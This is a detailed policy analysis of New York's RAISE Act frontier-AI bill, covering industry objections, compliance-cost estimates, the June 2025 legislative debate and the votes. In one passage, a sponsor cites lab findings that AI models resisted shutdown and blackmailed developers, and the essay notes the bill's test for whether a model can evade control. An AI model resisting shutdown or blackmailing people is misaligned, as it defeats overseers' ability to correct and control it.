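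Several of the May complaints concerned provisions that were no longer in the bill when it came to a vote. In its letter, the R Street Institute objected to the yearly audit, fines that rose with a company's computing budget, and the bill's reach over developers with no tie to New York. The sponsors had changed all three by 9 June. The investors and the Consumer Technology Association had warned that there were hardly any qualified auditors to hire, and the sponsors dropped the audit on the same day as the association's memo. The dates are consistent with the letters having had some effect, but nobody involved has said that they did.

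Other opponents objected to provisions that were no longer in the bill. CCIA (2025) told Hochul that the bill would ban the standard legal protections developers use to manage the risk of misuse. Earlier prints had restricted contracts that shift liability, but the B print did not.

### Fifty sets of rules

NetChoice's *Veto request for New York Senate Bill S6953B* (2025) opened by arguing that, because AI services cross state lines, a "potentially contradictory" collection of state laws would become "an untenable compliance nightmare". The R Street Institute letter added that New York would make itself "a de facto national regulator". This is a somewhat different concern. If every developer followed New York's rules everywhere, there would be less of a patchwork of state rules, but people in other states would have had no vote on them.

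The sponsors agreed that a federal law would be better. In Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*, Gounardes said that "Congress can't seem to legislate its way out of a paper bag these days." Encode, the advocacy group that backed the bill, pointed out in a published list of replies to its critics that Congress had passed no major technology regulation in over twenty years, except perhaps the TikTok ban.

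Contrary to one complaint, the bill that passed in June would not have contradicted California's SB 53, because a developer could have obeyed both by following the stricter rule on each point. The complaint about duplicated work was sound, because a developer would still have had to track two definitions of a covered company, two definitions of a reportable incident and two deadlines.

Events have since partly tested this objection. *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California on Frontier AI* (Phillips-Robins and Singer, 2026) found that the final law copied much of SB 53 word for word, and that the worst fears about a flood of state laws "have not borne fruit" for frontier models. Similar bills in Michigan and Utah also overlapped with California's law. Tech:NYC (2025) welcomed the signing as a step toward "reducing patchwork policy".

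New York and California converged because Hochul rewrote the bill to copy California's law, although Bores had expected other states to copy New York's. If she had signed the June text, the two states would have created distinct systems within three months of each other.

In *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), the law firm Wiley called the final law "another unique state standard" because New York requires incident reports within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days. In its *AIN Statement on RAISE Act*, the American Innovators Network thanked Hochul for her amendments but still complained of "a growing patchwork".

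In a January 2026 coalition letter to Congress, *Urging Federal Preemption of Certain State Laws and Regulations* (2026), Americans for Prosperity said that regulatory fragmentation was growing. That claim covers all state AI laws, including those on chatbots and discrimination, so it is compatible with the finding about frontier models. A federal law also need not differ much from the state laws. LawAI describes a 2026 federal proposal, GAAIA, with transparency and reporting duties like those in California and New York.

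### Whether "unreasonable risk" meant strict liability

Under strict liability, a company pays for harm its product causes even if it took reasonable care, which would protect it under a negligence standard. The opponents mostly avoided the term "strict liability" but described something close to it. *The Wrong Fix*, a critique by Alliance for the Future, which opposes most AI regulation, argued that a developer whose model someone misused "would have to prove they were not responsible".

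Opponents repeatedly used cars as an analogy. NetChoice wrote that nobody holds a carmaker liable when a driver speeds, the R Street Institute used the example of holding carmakers liable for every accident on the road, and Alliance for the Future described Ford having to pay because a criminal drove one of its trucks to a crime. The sponsors also used carmakers as an example, because they are required to fit seatbelts.

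The B print that the New York State Senate published was much closer to a seatbelt rule. Injured people could not sue under it, the maximum penalty did not grow with the damage, and the attorney general could act before any damage occurred. The text did not reverse the burden of proof, so she would have had to prove the violation, and the developer could still argue that someone else was responsible.

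NetChoice argued that phrases such as "reasonably foreseeable" would expose developers to massive liability. That phrase occurs only once in the B print, in the clause that protects developers from blame for what other people do. Under that clause, developers would not be blamed for the "unforeseen, creative misuses by bad actors" that worried NetChoice.

The objection is stronger against the ban on deploying a model that posed an unreasonable risk. The ban did not mention the developer's care, so a company that had fully followed its own protocol could still have broken the law. Courts usually weigh the burden of further precautions when they decide what is unreasonable, so a careful developer would probably have won, but the text did not guarantee that. Someone suing for ordinary negligence might also have cited a breach of the act as evidence, since the bill did not change other law.

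Some objections were to the bill's vagueness rather than its strictness. Encode replied that "unreasonable risk" was a familiar legal standard, that very specific rules would soon be out of date, and that industry would have opposed those too. Bores had said much the same on the podcast. The term is familiar, but courts know what is unreasonable for a driver because they have decided very many driving cases, and they have decided none about how much risk of an engineered pandemic is acceptable. Ranjit Singh of the think tank Data & Society told Transformer that much would depend on how the attorney general interpreted "reasonable".

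Encode also understated the bill's requirements when it wrote that developers would only have to report how they tested for severe risks. The B print also required safeguards and banned some releases.

During the negotiation, Hochul's office removed the ban and the requirement for standards that reasonably reduce risk, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025), so neither side's prediction about this standard will be tested soon. Under the final law, companies choose their methods and must then follow what they have published.

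Rinehart, the analyst whose cost estimate appears below, saw a contradiction in the bill's duties and asked why a company should face a separate reasonableness test if an audit had already certified its protocol. But the sponsors had removed the audit two days before he published, leaving only the reasonableness test. He also asked why a company with effective protocols should keep records for five years. Investigators would need those records if a protocol turned out not to have worked.

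### Clark's reservations

Clark's posts of 13 June were more specific than most of the letters. He called key definitions "overly broad/unclear", and Dazed reported his complaint that a company would get no chance to correct a deficient safety plan before penalties applied. He thought the 72-hour reporting deadline was very short and that the broad definition of a safety incident would produce needless reports, distracting companies from real problems. He also worried about fines of millions of dollars for minor technical violations. He wrote that state bills should stick to transparency and avoid being too prescriptive.

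Bores replied publicly that parts of this were misleading. He said courts normally reserve maximum fines for severe violations, that financial companies in New York already had to report cyber incidents within 72 hours, and that a right to correct violations first would make enforcement "effectively toothless".

Clark was right that the bill gave companies no period for corrections. He was also literally right about the fines, because the $10 million maximum applied to a first violation of any duty in the main section. But the penalty had to reflect the violation's severity, so a company that published its protocol a few days late had little reason to expect a fine near the maximum.

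The reporting duty looks lighter than he suggested. Mowshowitz, an independent writer on AI who supported the bill, went through it clause by clause in *RTFB the RAISE Act* (2025) and drafted a two-sentence sample report, giving the date of a break-in and saying that it raised concern about further ones. Such a report would take minutes to write, but deciding within three days whether odd model behavior was "demonstrable evidence" of a greater risk of mass death would be harder. The final law keeps the 72-hour deadline but narrows the events to report, so nobody will know before 2027 whether the state gets too many reports or hardly any.

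### Free speech

NetChoice also made a constitutional argument. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, found that a California law compelled speech by requiring businesses to give opinions on the potential harms of their own websites. NetChoice argued that a duty to describe methods for reducing "the risk of critical harm" would also compel speech.

Encode's list of replies does not address this point. New York is outside the Ninth Circuit, so that court's decision would not bind a federal court there, and a judge might distinguish a company's opinion about its product from an account of its safety procedures. The argument also applies to the final law, which still requires companies to publish their approach to catastrophic risk, so a company could raise it in court after January 2027.

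### Smaller companies

Tech:NYC warned of heavy burdens on "startups and smaller companies". Brianna January of the Chamber of Progress, quoted by Mowshowitz, called the act "an eviction notice for New York's 9,000 AI startups". The investors and the R Street Institute letter both put the number of such startups at just over 2,000.

The American Innovators Network argued that the $100 million threshold would not protect these companies. Its campaign page *Protect New York's Tech Economy*, published after the vote, said the threshold counted costs over the whole life of a company and included all its research, so that "every startup will eventually be covered". The threshold did count costs over a company's whole life, but the claim about research is wrong, because the B print counted only the computing for final training runs of frontier models. A startup that builds an app on someone else's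 model could operate indefinitely without any of its spending counting toward the threshold.

The American Innovators Network also wrote that more organizations would reach the $100 million threshold as training became more efficient. But greater efficiency makes a given model cheaper to train, which would move companies further from the threshold unless they spent the savings on much larger models. The leading companies tend to do that, but small ones can't afford to.

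The AI Alliance said on its campaign page that anyone spending more than $5 million on a distilled model had duties under the act. This overlooks the separate $100 million test for the developer. The group also reported there that 71 percent of New York's AI startups work on applications, which tends to support the sponsors' position.

Mowshowitz thought that only one existing model, xAI's Grok 3, was likely to exceed 10^26 operations, and that the bill would have "zero impact" on anyone but a handful of companies. This is true of the bill's direct duties, but small companies could still have suffered if the large ones withheld models they depended on. Most of the letters that mention startups rely on this possibility, explicitly or implicitly.

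The bill could also have applied directly to a few small companies. Transformer gave the example of Safe Superintelligence, a company started by the OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever that was thought to be training large models without any revenue. If Clark had such companies in mind, his worry about "smaller companies" was reasonable, and Gounardes did not address it by answering that he had designed the bill not to apply to small companies. The final law's revenue test exempts companies like these.

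Some complaints about small organizations applied to other bills. The American Innovators Network warned in a memo that teachers, students and domestic violence services might face legal trouble for using AI, according to City & State. The RAISE Act could not have affected such users, but the memo also covered a broader bill on AI systems and another on training data. Tech:NYC likewise complained about several bills in a single paragraph.

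Asked about the memo, Bores told City & State that he would not take advice from a company that had hired Daniel Penny, who was acquitted over a death on the New York subway. Gounardes said that the industry's biggest voices had funded Donald Trump's campaign, but neither remark addressed the memo's arguments.

### Open-weight models

The AI Alliance predicted that the bill would be "a de facto ban" in New York on releasing large open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. It argued that because developers cannot control a model after people download it, a difficulty Labenz had raised on the podcast, they could not meet a duty to anticipate and reduce misuse.

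Encode replied that nothing in the bill was incompatible with open release. It said the security requirements covered only models "within the large developer's control" and that the bill had no rules on derivative models, which are versions other people make from the original. Both statements match the B print. The AI Alliance also objected on its campaign page that developers would have to monitor how people used published weights and report unauthorized use within 72 hours. The bill did not require monitoring. The 72 hours began when a developer learned of an incident, and it is hard to use openly released weights without authorization.

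The remaining problem is the ban on unreasonable risk, because a developer's tests had to account for people modifying the model. The more dangerous a model's underlying ability, the more likely that a company could lawfully sell access to the model but not publish its weights.

Rinehart wrote in his article that leading companies increasingly rely on filters and monitoring outside the model, and he took this as a sign that the market was outpacing the bill. The bill did not favor one method over another, and a company could have described its filters in its protocol. But filters run on the company's own servers, so a person who downloads the weights can run the model without them.

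The AI Alliance was right that the bill would burden open developers more, but wrong to call it a ban in 2025, when by Bores's account no product was close to being prohibited. The final law doesn't contain the prohibition, so there is no way to know whether it would have started to matter later.

### Keeping models out of New York

A company that disliked the act could refuse to serve New York. The AI Alliance expected providers of free models to bar New York companies from using them, leaving those companies to pay for alternatives or use outdated models. Zeff noted that tough technology rules in Europe had similarly led companies to hold products back.

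Bores told Zeff that he did not want to underestimate "political pettiness", but that companies had no economic reason to withdraw from the state with the third-largest economy in the country. Encode added that opponents had predicted an exodus over three earlier bills, on children's social media feeds, health privacy and the right to repair electronics, and that none had happened. The health privacy bill was a poor example because it had passed the legislature but was not yet law.

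The bill applied to models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York", so a developer in California could have avoided it by blocking New York customers. But the developer would have lost their revenue to avoid duties that it largely had to perform for California and the European Union anyway, which would be an odd choice for a model sold by subscription. Blocking New York is more plausible for free open-weight models, which bring in no direct revenue, and Bores should have given a better answer to the prediction in that case.

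The objection that the bill would drive companies away remains untested because the law does not apply until 2027. The law also omits the provision of the June bill most likely to make a company leave, so even if none withdraws in 2027, that would be little evidence of whether the June bill would have driven companies away.

### Harms that had not happened

The R Street Institute letter called the bill premature. Its signatories said the bill lacked a clear goal, a rationale and a case that the benefits would exceed the costs. Later the American Innovators Network wrote of "hypothetical harms", and the Chamber of Progress told Hochul that nobody had "demonstrated urgency", according to Transformer.

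Encode pointed to the International AI Safety Report and to OpenAI's warning about novices and biological threats, and asked whether opponents wanted the world to wait for a catastrophe before acting. That question is less decisive than it sounds, because it applies to any imaginable disaster. The letter's demand for a cost-benefit case was fair in principle, but nobody had the probabilities needed to make one.

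One of the critics' better points concerned the exemption for universities. In its letter, the R Street Institute asked why, if these models were inherently dangerous, the bill should exempt Empire AI, the state-backed research project at New York universities. Bores had answered that universities lack the commercial motive to skip a safety plan. His answer addresses the risk of rushed development but not of theft or accident, and a stolen university model would be as dangerous as any other.

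Rinehart argued that the real obstacle to making biological, chemical or nuclear weapons is getting hold of dangerous materials, so controls should apply to those materials. He also cited Narayanan and Kapoor, who argue that making a model safe does little to stop malicious use. The laboratory trial of February 2026 found no significant gain for novices using models, which fits his view of biological weapons. But a state can control materials and also ask companies what their models can do.

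His argument also does not apply to computer crime, which requires no materials. Since the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026, it is no longer reasonable to call crimes committed by models hypothetical, though the break-in does not show that a billion-dollar crime is likely. Supporters were also wrong about the timing. Encode had written that some experts thought the severe harms might begin in 2025, but nobody has reported one from that year.

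In a related objection, the AI Alliance called the bill's count of training operations "a bad proxy for actual risk", because smaller models were already competing with the largest ones, and declared the bill obsolete before the vote. The bill's distillation clause partly addressed this objection. The final law keeps the same count but drops the clause, so the criticism applies more strongly to the law than to the bill.

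### Rules that favor the biggest companies

The investors' concern about regulatory capture was that audits would favor "established, large corporations" over startups, because a big company can absorb the delay and the cost. This is narrower than the usual meaning of the term, in which an industry comes to control the rules meant to restrain it. The American Innovators Network wrote that the act would hand much of the market to "entrenched tech companies", and Alliance for the Future imagined the largest firms negotiating exemptions behind closed doors.

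The bill's text makes it hard to believe that it would have favored large companies over most startups, which had no duties under it. Groups that include the supposed beneficiaries also opposed the bill. Meta is a member of the AI Alliance, and both Google and Meta are members of Tech:NYC and NetChoice. Companies sometimes misjudge their interests, but they don't often pay trade groups to fight bills that would help them.

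The argument does hold for a company just below the frontier. Suppose a newcomer has spent $110 million on training and its rival has spent $5 billion. Both need a protocol, tests and lawyers, and both face the same $10 million maximum fine for a first violation, which is 9 percent of the newcomer's training budget and 0.2 percent of the rival's. The percentage fines in the original print would have treated the two alike. In its letter, the R Street Institute had complained that such fines penalized "the very resources that drive AI research", but the flat fines that replaced them favor the largest companies.

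The final law exempts newcomers from the heavier duties until their revenue grows. It also follows a text that AI companies and startups had urged Hochul to adopt, Axios reported. If this is regulatory capture, it is a more familiar kind, and none of the opponents who had warned of capture seems to have objected to it.

### Rinehart's estimate of the compliance cost

Will Rinehart, a senior fellow at the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, was the only one of these opponents to estimate how much work the bill would require. He published his estimate in *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic* (Rinehart, 2025) on 11 June, the day before the vote. The figures are his own, since the institute takes no positions.

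Rinehart asked several leading language models to read the act and estimate how many hours a frontier model company would need to comply. The estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours for the first year, which he described as "effectively requiring a full-time employee", and from 280 to 1,600 hours for each later year.

At 40 hours a week, a full-time employee works 2,080 hours over 52 weeks. The first-year range therefore equals the work of between half and one and a third full-time employees, and the range for later years equals between an eighth and three quarters of one. "One full-time employee" is a fair estimate for the first year but too high for later years. Bores cited the figure on the Assembly floor the next day.

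Rinehart had tried the method before in AEI's *How much might AI legislation cost in the US*. He told ChatGPT, Claude and Grok to act as compliance officers at companies subject to new California privacy rules and a federal reporting rule, and compared their answers with official estimates. In June he wrote that the models had often come close to the official figures, with higher costs in later years. The version of the study on the forum LessWrong, *How much might AI legislation cost in the U.S*, said more bluntly that the models had consistently predicted much higher costs.

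Agreement with an official estimate would not prove much, because official estimates are forecasts too and a language model may have read them during training. A real check would require the hours that companies actually worked, and no company had worked any under the RAISE Act. The wide spread in the models' answers could mean that the bill's effects were unpredictable, as Rinehart concluded, but it could equally mean that language models are poor at estimating hours. Mowshowitz, who opposed Rinehart on the bill, also used a language model for a forecast, asking OpenAI's o3-pro how many companies the bill would cover by 2029.

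The estimate was also out of date. Rinehart described audits, whistleblower protections and fines of 5 to 15 percent of compute costs, none of which were in the B print. An anonymous document gives some idea of how much this matters. Someone used Claude to produce *New York RAISE Act Compliance Analysis* and published it with a notice that the content is unverified. Its totals are close to the top of Rinehart's ranges, though nothing on the page connects it with him. It divides the hours by task:

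| Task | First year | Each later year | In the B print |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing and updating the protocol | 400–600 | 80–120 | Yes |
| Keeping records | 200–300 | 100–150 | Yes |
| Publishing, and dealing with the state | 150–200 | 60–80 | Yes |
| Yearly outside audit | 300–400 | 200–280 | No |
| Incident reports | 100–150 | 50–80 | Yes |
| Whistleblower program | 200–250 | 60–80 | No |
| Legal work, contracts and training | 400–500 | 200–250 | Partly |
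| Protocol before training | 150–200 | 50–75 | No |
| Sum of the rows | 1,900–2,600 | 800–1,115 | |
| Total given in the document | 2,100–2,800 | 1,200–1,600 | |
| Sum without the three tasks cut | 1,250–1,750 | 490–680 | |

The document's totals exceed the sum of its rows by 200 hours in the first year and by 400 or more in later years, which is a good reason not to rely on any of these numbers. If the proportions are roughly right, the June cuts removed about a third of the first year's work.

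The table below converts Rinehart's hours into dollars, which he did not do himself. The lower rate is $150 an hour including benefits and overhead, or $312,000 a year for one employee. The higher is $500 an hour, a plausible rate for outside lawyers. The last column compares the results with the bill's $100 million threshold.

| Rinehart's estimate | Hours | At $150 | At $500 | Share of $100 million |
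|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year, lowest | 1,070 | $160,500 | $535,000 | 0.16–0.54% |
| First year, highest | 2,810 | $421,500 | $1,405,000 | 0.42–1.4% |
| Later year, lowest | 280 | $42,000 | $140,000 | 0.04–0.14% |
| Later year, highest | 1,600 | $240,000 | $800,000 | 0.24–0.80% |

Even at the highest estimate, with lawyers doing all the work, the first year would cost about 1.4 percent of the smallest budget the bill covered, or 0.14 percent for a company that had spent $1 billion. Over ten years at $150 an hour, the estimates range from about $0.5 million to $2.6 million. In September, Rinehart (2025), in *The hidden price tag of California's AI oversight bill*, used four language models to estimate that a California bill on automated decisions, which would have covered ordinary businesses, could cost an individual firm $2 million to $6 million over a decade. By his own method, the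 RAISE Act was cheap for the companies it applied to.

Paperwork was probably not the main cost, though. The hours in the anonymous breakdown cover writing the protocol and recording the tests, but not running the tests or securing the weights against a hostile state. A company that already does these things would pay little extra, but one that doesn't might need a whole team. The bill is meant to make companies do this work, but it would still cost them money.

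The figures also leave out legal risk. A 5 percent chance each year of the maximum $10 million fine would have an expected annual cost of $500,000, more than the highest first-year figure at $150 an hour. Companies would also spend money to avoid being the defendant in the first case where a New York judge decides what is unreasonable.

Delay could cost even more. A company with revenue of $500 million takes in about $42 million a month. If it lost 5 percent of that while waiting a month for lawyers to approve a new model, the delay would cost about $2.1 million, five times the highest first-year figure at the same rate. Despite the concerns in the R Street Institute's letter about the original bill, the B print imposed no waiting period and required no state approval, so any delay would have depended on how cautious the company chose to be.

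If a company withheld a model altogether, its customers would bear much of the loss, which an estimate based on compliance officers' hours would leave out. Such an estimate would also leave out the value of any harm the bill prevented. Reducing the yearly chance of a $1 billion disaster by 0.1 percentage points would have been worth $1 million a year, but neither side could say whether the actual benefit was higher than that or zero.

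## Questions and votes on the floor, 12 June 2025

Members of the Assembly questioned Bores about the RAISE Act for about 90 minutes on 12 June. The Senate had passed the same text earlier that day, and no senator asked Gounardes a question. The bill apparently never had a hearing, so the Assembly debate was the main public occasion for legislators to question the sponsors' case.

### One speech in the Senate

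The Senate convened at 1:38 p.m. and moved quickly through a long list of bills. In the official stenographic record, the New York State Senate's *Regular Session* (2025), the RAISE Act comes between a property tax exemption in Nassau County and an amendment to the Real Property Tax Law. The secretary read the bill's title and last section and called the roll. Gounardes then briefly explained his vote.

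A senator who wants to debate a bill says "lay it aside" when the secretary reads its title. Senator Palumbo did this with two prison bills that day, but nobody did it with the RAISE Act. Later in the session, Gounardes did take questions about a state loan to the City of Dunkirk. Senator Borrello, whose district includes the city, asked whether he had ever been there, whether he had spoken to its elected officials and how much it collected in property tax. Gounardes had done neither and did not know the amount, but he knew that Dunkirk had just raised its property taxes by 84 percent.

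Gounardes said in his speech that he was talking about the most expensive technology at "the highest level of computing power", not about chatbots or asking ChatGPT a question. This distinction is loose, because companies run their chatbots on their largest models. His press release that day, on the New York State Senate site, had asked parents to imagine a child using a powerful AI without safeguards.

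He cited leading computer scientists, whom he did not name, and the heads of AI companies. He said that the chief executive of Anthropic had written in the New York Times the week before that the company was creating something it did not fully understand. According to him, the chief executive had also asked the government to require a safety plan, guardrails and a "pull-the-plug contingency plan". In the article, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, opposed the proposed ten-year block on state AI laws and asked for a national transparency standard. Amodei therefore supported making companies publish their safety plans, but mainly as a federal requirement. The RAISE Act had no pull-the-plug rule like the one in California's SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. The New York bill only required them to test whether a model could evade control.

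Gounardes told senators that companies would have to write safety plans "for the creation of their models". The B print, the version they were voting on, required a plan before deployment. Three days earlier, the sponsors had removed the requirement for a plan before training. He was right that New York would be the first state with such a requirement if the bill became law soon, but California became the first when Governor Newsom signed SB 53 in September.

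His strongest claim was that the technology was "right now" fully capable of creating chemical and biological weapons. But the press release quoted a much weaker finding from OpenAI, that its latest model was "on the cusp" of helping novices with a known biological threat.

### The Assembly's questions

A viewer who watched the whole Assembly debate transcribed parts of it and paraphrased the rest. She warned readers that she had sharpened the paraphrases for readability and entertainment. She transcribed the exchanges with Jake Blumencranz and Brian Maher, part of Daniel Norber's question and part of Lester Chang's remarks. Most of what follows from Mary Beth Walsh, Michael Novakhov and Steven Otis is her paraphrase, which is more reliable on the subject of an exchange than on its tone.

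Otis, a Democrat who chaired the Assembly's Science and Technology Committee, spoke in support. The other six were Republicans. Some of their doubts also appear in the trade groups' letters, including the preference for a federal law and the complaint that the harms were hypothetical. The viewer's highlights include no question about the ban on releasing dangerous models, the provision with the most legal risk for companies, or about the audit the sponsors had just removed.

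### Why 87 deaths would not count

Blumencranz asked about the definition of critical harm, which required at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. He asked how the bill would treat a frontier model that brought down a plane carrying 87 passengers, compared with one that brought down a plane carrying 110.

Bores answered that existing common law dealt with liability after the fact. He said the bill was meant to name the extreme cases that developers had to plan for and develop tests to prevent, and the sponsors "had to draw the line somewhere". Blumencranz suggested the number was therefore "a little arbitrary". Bores agreed that any number was a choice and said this one was meant to point to the extreme cases.

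His answer fits the bill's text. The B print did not change the law on lawsuits, so the families of 87 passengers could still have sued the developer. But they would have had to win under ordinary rules of fault, which courts had little experience applying to AI models.

Bores could have given a stronger answer. A developer had to consider what a model might do before releasing it, and a model that can bring down a plane carrying 87 people can also bring down a larger one, so the same safety plan would have had to cover both. The threshold would have mattered more for dangers that are unlikely ever to hurt 100 people at once, such as a model that helps poisoners choose their methods. A developer could have left those out of its plan.

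The number of deaths also mattered less after a crash. A developer had to report a known case of critical harm within 72 hours, and 87 deaths would not have qualified. But the developer also had to report a model's autonomous behavior if it was evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, and it would be hard to argue that destroying an airliner was not such evidence.

Blumencranz did not ask about the condition that no human play a meaningful part in the crime, which would have excluded more crashes than the casualty threshold. If a hacker had directed the model step by step, even 110 deaths would not have been critical harm.

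The final law sets the threshold at more than 50 people, so the plane with 87 passengers would now meet that part of the test. The lower number came from the governor's decision to follow California's SB 53, and there is no sign that this exchange influenced it.

### Spreadsheets and discrimination

Maher asked about an Excel spreadsheet that sorts 500 companies by name. He said the sorting could in theory be discriminatory if the names at the end of the alphabet belonged disproportionately to an Asian population, and asked whether there would be "punitive liability".

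Bores said no and gave four reasons. The bill created no new right for private people to sue. Excel would not meet the general definition of artificial intelligence, and it was certainly not a frontier model. Nothing in the bill concerned bias or discrimination, which he called real problems that other legislation should address.

All four are consistent with the B print, and the third alone would have been enough. Sorting 500 names takes a few thousand comparisons, whereas the bill's threshold was 10^26 operations, counting only those used to train a model. Excel's sorting function involves no training. The bill also placed its duties on developers, so a person who only used a program, even one built on a frontier model, had no duties under it.

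The question made sense in that session, though it sounds odd for this bill. Legislators had several AI bills before them, and at least one dealt with discrimination by automated systems. A member who had read or heard about the American Innovators Network's memo against three of them could easily have mistakenly applied a complaint about another bill to the RAISE Act. Bores's answer probably helped the listening members more than a better question would have, because it told them which bill they were voting on.

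### Frightening the public, and waiting for Washington

Norber worried about how the bill would look. He asked whether AI would turn out like the film *Terminator 2* or be the best thing that ever happened to humanity, and said "we don't wanna scare anybody with this bill". He said New York would now be admitting it needed protection from biological warfare, and asked whether other states were agreeing to similar laws.

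The bill's text would not have alarmed many people, since it consists mostly of definitions and record-keeping rules. But the sponsors' publicity gave Norber some reason for concern. Gounardes's press release of the same day said that AI in the wrong hands posed "catastrophic risks to humanity". Neither Norber nor Bores had evidence about whether people find such laws frightening or reassuring. Several other states had similar bills, but none had yet enacted one.

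Norber also asked whether the state could rely on existing federal agencies. Bores called it a "great question for whichever party is currently controlling these agencies", which in June 2025 was Norber's party. His reply did not address the substance of the question. No federal agency was then requiring AI developers to write safety plans. An executive order by President Biden had directed companies to report training runs above 10^26 operations, the same number as in the RAISE Act, but President Trump had revoked it in January 2025.

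Walsh asked whether a federal solution would be preferable, and Bores agreed that it would. But Congress was not offering one, and it was still considering the proposed ten-year block on state AI laws. A member who voted no so that Congress could decide might therefore have been choosing no rules at all.

She also asked whether the bill would help or hinder AI development in New York. According to the paraphrase, Bores said it would help, because it would save the companies from themselves. He presumably meant that a disaster would damage the whole industry and that competition might tempt a company to take the risk. That argument applies to the AI industry everywhere and gives no particular reason to expect more development in New York. His reported answer also does not address critics' prediction that companies would withhold their models from the state.

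### Whether anyone would die

Chang, drawing on what he called his training in AI and cyber issues, said he could see companies using AI in the markets, fashion and animation. He said large institutions were "probably not doing anything nefarious" and wanted to sell things at a profit. "But I don't see deaths," he said. The only dangers he could see were scams and the theft of secrets and money.

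This doubt concerned the premise of the whole bill, and it was reasonable on the evidence available that day. The cases of misuse in the sponsors' press releases involved fraud, surveillance and stolen access to AI services, and none had killed anyone. According to the viewer's account, Bores replied that the sponsors were more concerned about bioterrorism, and that he was excited about what AI could do for cyber defense. He was asking members to guard against something that had not happened, based on tests that OpenAI and others had run.

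The bill was closer to Chang's concerns than either man suggested. Its definition of critical harm included $1 billion in damage to money or property, even if no one died. A model that stole that much without meaningful human intervention would have met the definition. The theft of a model's weights, which are among an AI company's most valuable secrets, was a safety incident if it increased the risk of critical harm. The bill did not cover ordinary scams by people, even if a chatbot wrote every message.

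Novakhov asked what problems the bill was trying to prevent. Bores again cited bioterrorism, then said that models sometimes refused to be shut down and had blackmailed their developers. Those claims came from laboratory results that Palisade Research and Anthropic had published weeks earlier.

The bill's definition of critical harm did not cover the blackmail of one engineer. The bill dealt with such behavior by requiring developers to test whether a model could evade control, and possibly by requiring them to report incidents. A company whose model made threats in a test would have had to decide whether this was "demonstrable evidence" of a greater risk of mass casualties. Anthropic might well have concluded that it was not, because its scenario was so contrived. So the blackmail example was a fair reason for the testing rule, but members could easily have taken it to mean that the bill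 banned such behavior.

### Whose memo?

On the floor, Bores repeatedly cited evidence from people who might have been expected to disagree with him. He mentioned that AI developers had themselves called for regulation, and he cited an estimate that a company would need one full-time employee to comply with the bill.

The calls were for regulation in general, not for this bill. If Bores had cited Anthropic's appeal a day later, a member could have replied with the reservations that its co-founder Jack Clark had posted by then.

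After the debate, the viewer first reported that Bores had cited the frontier developers' own memos for the estimate. This surprised her because companies that dislike a bill have reason to exaggerate its cost, and she asked Bores's office for the document. A reader checked the transcript and pointed out that Bores had attributed the figure to what "came in as an opposition memo", without saying that a developer had written it. The reader thought the memo was the article by Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, published the day before the vote. The viewer agreed that the word "they" had been ambiguous and corrected her account. She also concluded that Bores had given the figure too much weight.

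Rinehart is almost certainly the source, since his article gives the same figure and the dates fit. Bores did not misrepresent who wrote the memo, at least in the passage the reader quoted. The figure was based on guesses by language models, and Rinehart's article described an earlier version of the bill, but a listener who heard "opposition" and "they estimated" might have thought that a company's lawyers had added up its costs.

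Rinehart's estimate was useful to Bores, the bill's sponsor, because Rinehart opposed the bill and had no motive to make the figure too low, but it counted only hours of compliance work. Bores therefore had good support for saying that the paperwork would be small for companies of this size. He had much less support if members understood him to mean that the whole cost of the law was one salary.

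### The votes

The Senate passed the bill 58 to 1 and the Assembly passed it 119 to 22. Jeremy Cooney, a Democrat from Rochester, cast the only no vote in the Senate and gave no reason. Among the Assembly members who voiced doubts, Chang came closest to stating a reason to vote no when he said he saw no deaths. Members also question bills they go on to support, so their questions are weak evidence of how they voted.

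The votes support Bores's description of the RAISE Act as a "bipartisan bill", which MLex's *New York lawmakers announce passage of frontier AI safety bill* (2025) quotes from his statement on its passage. The Senate confirmed four parole commissioners that day by 37 to 18 and passed a prison oversight bill by 36 to 23, with Republicans casting nearly all the votes against. None of those Republicans voted against the RAISE Act. In the Assembly, Republicans held 47 seats, so even if all 22 votes against the bill came from them, more than half of the party's members did not oppose it. FastDemocracy's *Relates to the training and use of artificial intelligence frontier models* (2025) lists Republican co-sponsors in that house, including Keith Brown and Michael Tannousis.

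The 90-minute debate probably changed few votes. Open States lists 48 sponsors of the Assembly bill, almost a third of the house and well over half of the 76 votes needed to pass it. The Speaker decides which bills reach the floor and rarely calls one he expects to fail. In the Senate, the Rules Committee had approved the bill by 20 to 0 that day, according to PolicyRisk, a bill-tracking service. The vote totals and speeches cannot show whether the debate changed anyone's mind. The questions are better evidence of which doubts members were willing to voice in public and how well Bores knew his bill.

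The totals are also weak evidence of which parts of the bill members liked. Members were voting on a three-day-old text at the end of a session in which they passed hundreds of bills. WXXI News reported after the vote that the developers' protocols would be subject to third-party review, a requirement the sponsors had already dropped. Some members may have made the same mistake, and their yes votes would be counted the same as those of members who were glad the audit requirement was gone.

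Both majorities were larger than the two-thirds needed to override a veto, which is 100 votes in the Assembly and 42 in the Senate. But members who vote for a bill often won't override a governor of their own party who vetoes it.

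## The negotiation with Governor Hochul, June to December 2025

After the votes of 12 June, the legislature held the RAISE Act for six months, until Hochul asked for it. She had championed state spending on computing for AI research. She had also blocked earlier attempts to restrict the technology, according to Bloomberg Law's *Venture Capitalists Lead Lobbying Against State AI Safety Bills* (2025), and by early August she had not said publicly whether she would sign the RAISE Act. Supporters and opponents used the time to try to persuade her.

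### The lobbying, and whether it cost "millions"

By August, the California startup investors Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator were backing a campaign for a veto. In mid-November, NetChoice and the American Innovators Network were still pressing Hochul to reject the bill, as Bloomberg Law's *Tech Groups Ramp Up Lobbying With NY Gov. Hochul on AI Measure* (2025) reported. Bores complained to Transformer that venture capital groups in California had declined to mark up his early drafts and were now spending money to defeat the bill.

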